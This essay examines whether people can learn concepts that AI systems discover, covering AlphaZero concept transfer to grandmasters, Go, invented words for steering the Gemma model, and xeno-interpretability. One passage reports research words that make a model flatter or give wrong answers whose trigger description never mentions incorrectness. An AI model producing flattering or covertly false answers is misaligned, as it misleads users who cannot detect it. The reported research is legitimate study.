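AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its network still developed many human chess concepts during training (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

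AlphaZero's network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search follows these moves and the likely replies many steps ahead. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the difference. For example, the preferred line might make a player's pieces more active. They also assumed that the concept appears in the network as a fixed pattern, which they represented as a list of weights, **v**, such that

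**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the network's activations at step *t* of the preferred and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The condition needs a margin because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it. Suppose three neurons have activations of 4, 1 and 2 in the preferred line and 1, 1 and 5 in the rejected one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give 4 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one, so they satisfy the condition at this step. The researchers compared each preferred line with several rejected ones, and favoured lists with mostly zero weights.

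To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Many of the resulting patterns were still familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers added two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students improved much more when trained on these positions than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

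The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They tried to reconstruct each concept's pattern from the activity that each set of games produced, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

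The novelty filter depends on what people play, which can differ from what they know. Schut and colleagues note that human players often choose a safer move over the best one because they have limited time and energy. A grandmaster may therefore know an idea well but rarely use it.

### Four grandmasters and 103 puzzles

The four players were among the best in the world. The 2023 preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

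| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first goes further up the board, provoking Black to chase it with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally considered a bad trade. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards.

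Other concepts were harder to learn. One involved prioritising space on the board over winning back lost pawns. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before any teaching, but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the principles players learn, such as bringing the king to safety early, influence which ideas they consider. AlphaZero never learned these principles from people. The chunks that help experts remember a board may therefore also make some moves less likely to occur to them.

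### What did the grandmasters learn?

The grandmasters could have improved for some reason other than learning the concepts. The test on networks included a control group of student networks trained on random positions, but the experiment with grandmasters had no control group. Players who had studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions might have improved as much, by learning to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for ideas that aren't obvious. They also point out that the puzzles varied in difficulty, which matters when there are only four per concept at each stage.

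The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. For whole-number changes that fit this pattern and average 0.85, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, but Schut and colleagues are right to call the study a proof of concept.

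The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

It is harder to tell how much the players understood explicitly. Their comments show that they could follow AlphaZero's plans in particular positions, but nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. They might have learned to choose better moves without being able to say what the puzzles had in common, as people apparently did in the Island Game. The researchers also had trouble describing what the puzzles had in common. They describe the concept behind the bishop's detour as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, often while improving the position of one's own pieces, but that description would fit many good chess moves.

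### Has Go changed?

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a match against Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that behind this move lay a general concept that people have yet to understand. Since 2017, anyone has been able to study with free programs that play better than any human.

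Shin and colleagues (2023) concluded that experts had played better since these programs appeared, and that the programs had helped by leading people to try new moves. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues that the same data suggest AI has had minimal impact on how well people play.

Even a large improvement would not show that players had learned new concepts. They could come closer to a program's standard by memorising the opening moves it plays most often, and other things about Go may have changed since 2016. To separate these explanations, researchers could test whether players choose better moves in unfamiliar positions where the same idea applies, as Schut and colleagues did in chess.

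### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach concepts that they could not put into words, but a grandmaster who has learned a concept this way may have trouble discussing it with another player. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts, arguing that familiar words can mislead researchers. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The neuron's concept probably differs from what people mean by sentiment, and a new name would remind researchers to look for the differences.

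Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can already describe anything by combining existing ones, because such descriptions may be too cumbersome to use. Someone without the word "house" could describe one every time, but could not easily talk about a houseboat. This is an argument for chunking, and it has the same limitation that a new word can slow people down at first, as calling certain aliens "windy" did. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that people can use a name to refer to a concept without understanding it.

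They also tested a way of adding words to a language model. They trained the list of numbers that represents each new word, using examples of answers that fit the word and answers that don't, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

One of their words was meant to capture what Gemma, a small Google model, treats as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. When they then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest, so the word had captured part of how Gemma scores answers. But the effect was small. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for "extremely good" ones and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

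Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple kinds of answer, such as flattering, very short or wrong ones. They measured how far each new word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

The new words closed 92 per cent of this gap on average. The researchers then asked Gemma what the words meant, and tested its answers by substituting them for the words in requests. Detailed descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83 per cent of the gap. The best one-word synonyms closed 39 per cent.

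Some of the synonyms would make no sense to a person, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65 per cent of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to four.

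A description can therefore control a model even if a person can't learn from it what the model does. The detailed description of the word for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap, so it made the model's answers even more wrong than the examples did. Yet it consisted of instructions to reply with random words, broken sentences and misspellings, and never mentioned being incorrect. Someone who read it would expect gibberish and might not suspect that a fluent answer was false.

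The new word that came closest to a machine's own concept was for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given the word, compared with 28 per cent when given five examples instead. All the learners in these tests were language models, so it is still not known whether a person could learn such a word well enough to predict a model.

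### Concepts with no human counterpart

People may never be able to learn some of a machine's concepts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign", and the study of them xeno-interpretability.

Part of their case is mathematical. Each way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups is a possible distinction. Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight states, which allow 2⁸, or 256, distinctions. If there are infinitely many states, the distinctions outnumber the finite descriptions, so some have no finite description. A real network has finitely many states, but most of the distinctions would still take far too long to describe.

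This is true of simple systems too. If a room's temperature can take any value, there are infinitely many ways to divide the temperatures into two groups, and most have no description. A thermostat uses only one of these divisions, so the others don't make it mysterious. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most distinctions are arbitrary, and count one as a representation only if the model reliably tracks something with it and uses it. They say it is an empirical question whether trained models contain any representations that people lack concepts for.

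Pierucci and colleagues make a more persuasive point about research methods. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it in a model, so they would find mostly familiar concepts even if the model also used unfamiliar ones. But language models learn mainly from human writing, so Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts.

They propose looking for patterns that researchers can find repeatedly and that have consistent effects when changed, but for which every description is poor or unstable. Such a pattern might still match a concept nobody has thought of. The neuron for cats and cars looked like a mixture for years before Cammarata suggested it detects a V shape. AlphaZero's concepts also had no names, but grandmasters may have learned some of them. To show that people cannot learn a concept, researchers would have to try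 to teach it, and even repeated failure might only mean they had chosen the wrong examples.

### Physics that no physicist understands

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, probably in the near future. He considers this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand, and calls it the "dystopia of future science". He hopes that new tools, possibly AI systems, can break such solutions into manageable chunks. These views appear in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins.

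Been Kim of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the AlphaZero study and both papers on new words, now concentrates on teaching people some of a network's knowledge. She draws on the "zone of proximal development", a term from education for what learners can do with help but not yet alone. This is one reason the AlphaZero study used grandmasters, who were most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts. Kim told Huckins that she feels some urgency because she has young children and wants them to keep the satisfaction of understanding something deeply.

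Teaching physicists may be harder than teaching chess grandmasters, who only have to find the right move, not explain it. According to the summary, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could not fully explain to their colleagues.

Krenn's hope also depends on whether the parts of a solution interact. Physicists could check independent parts one at a time, but to check interacting parts, they would first have to learn a new concept that combines several of them.
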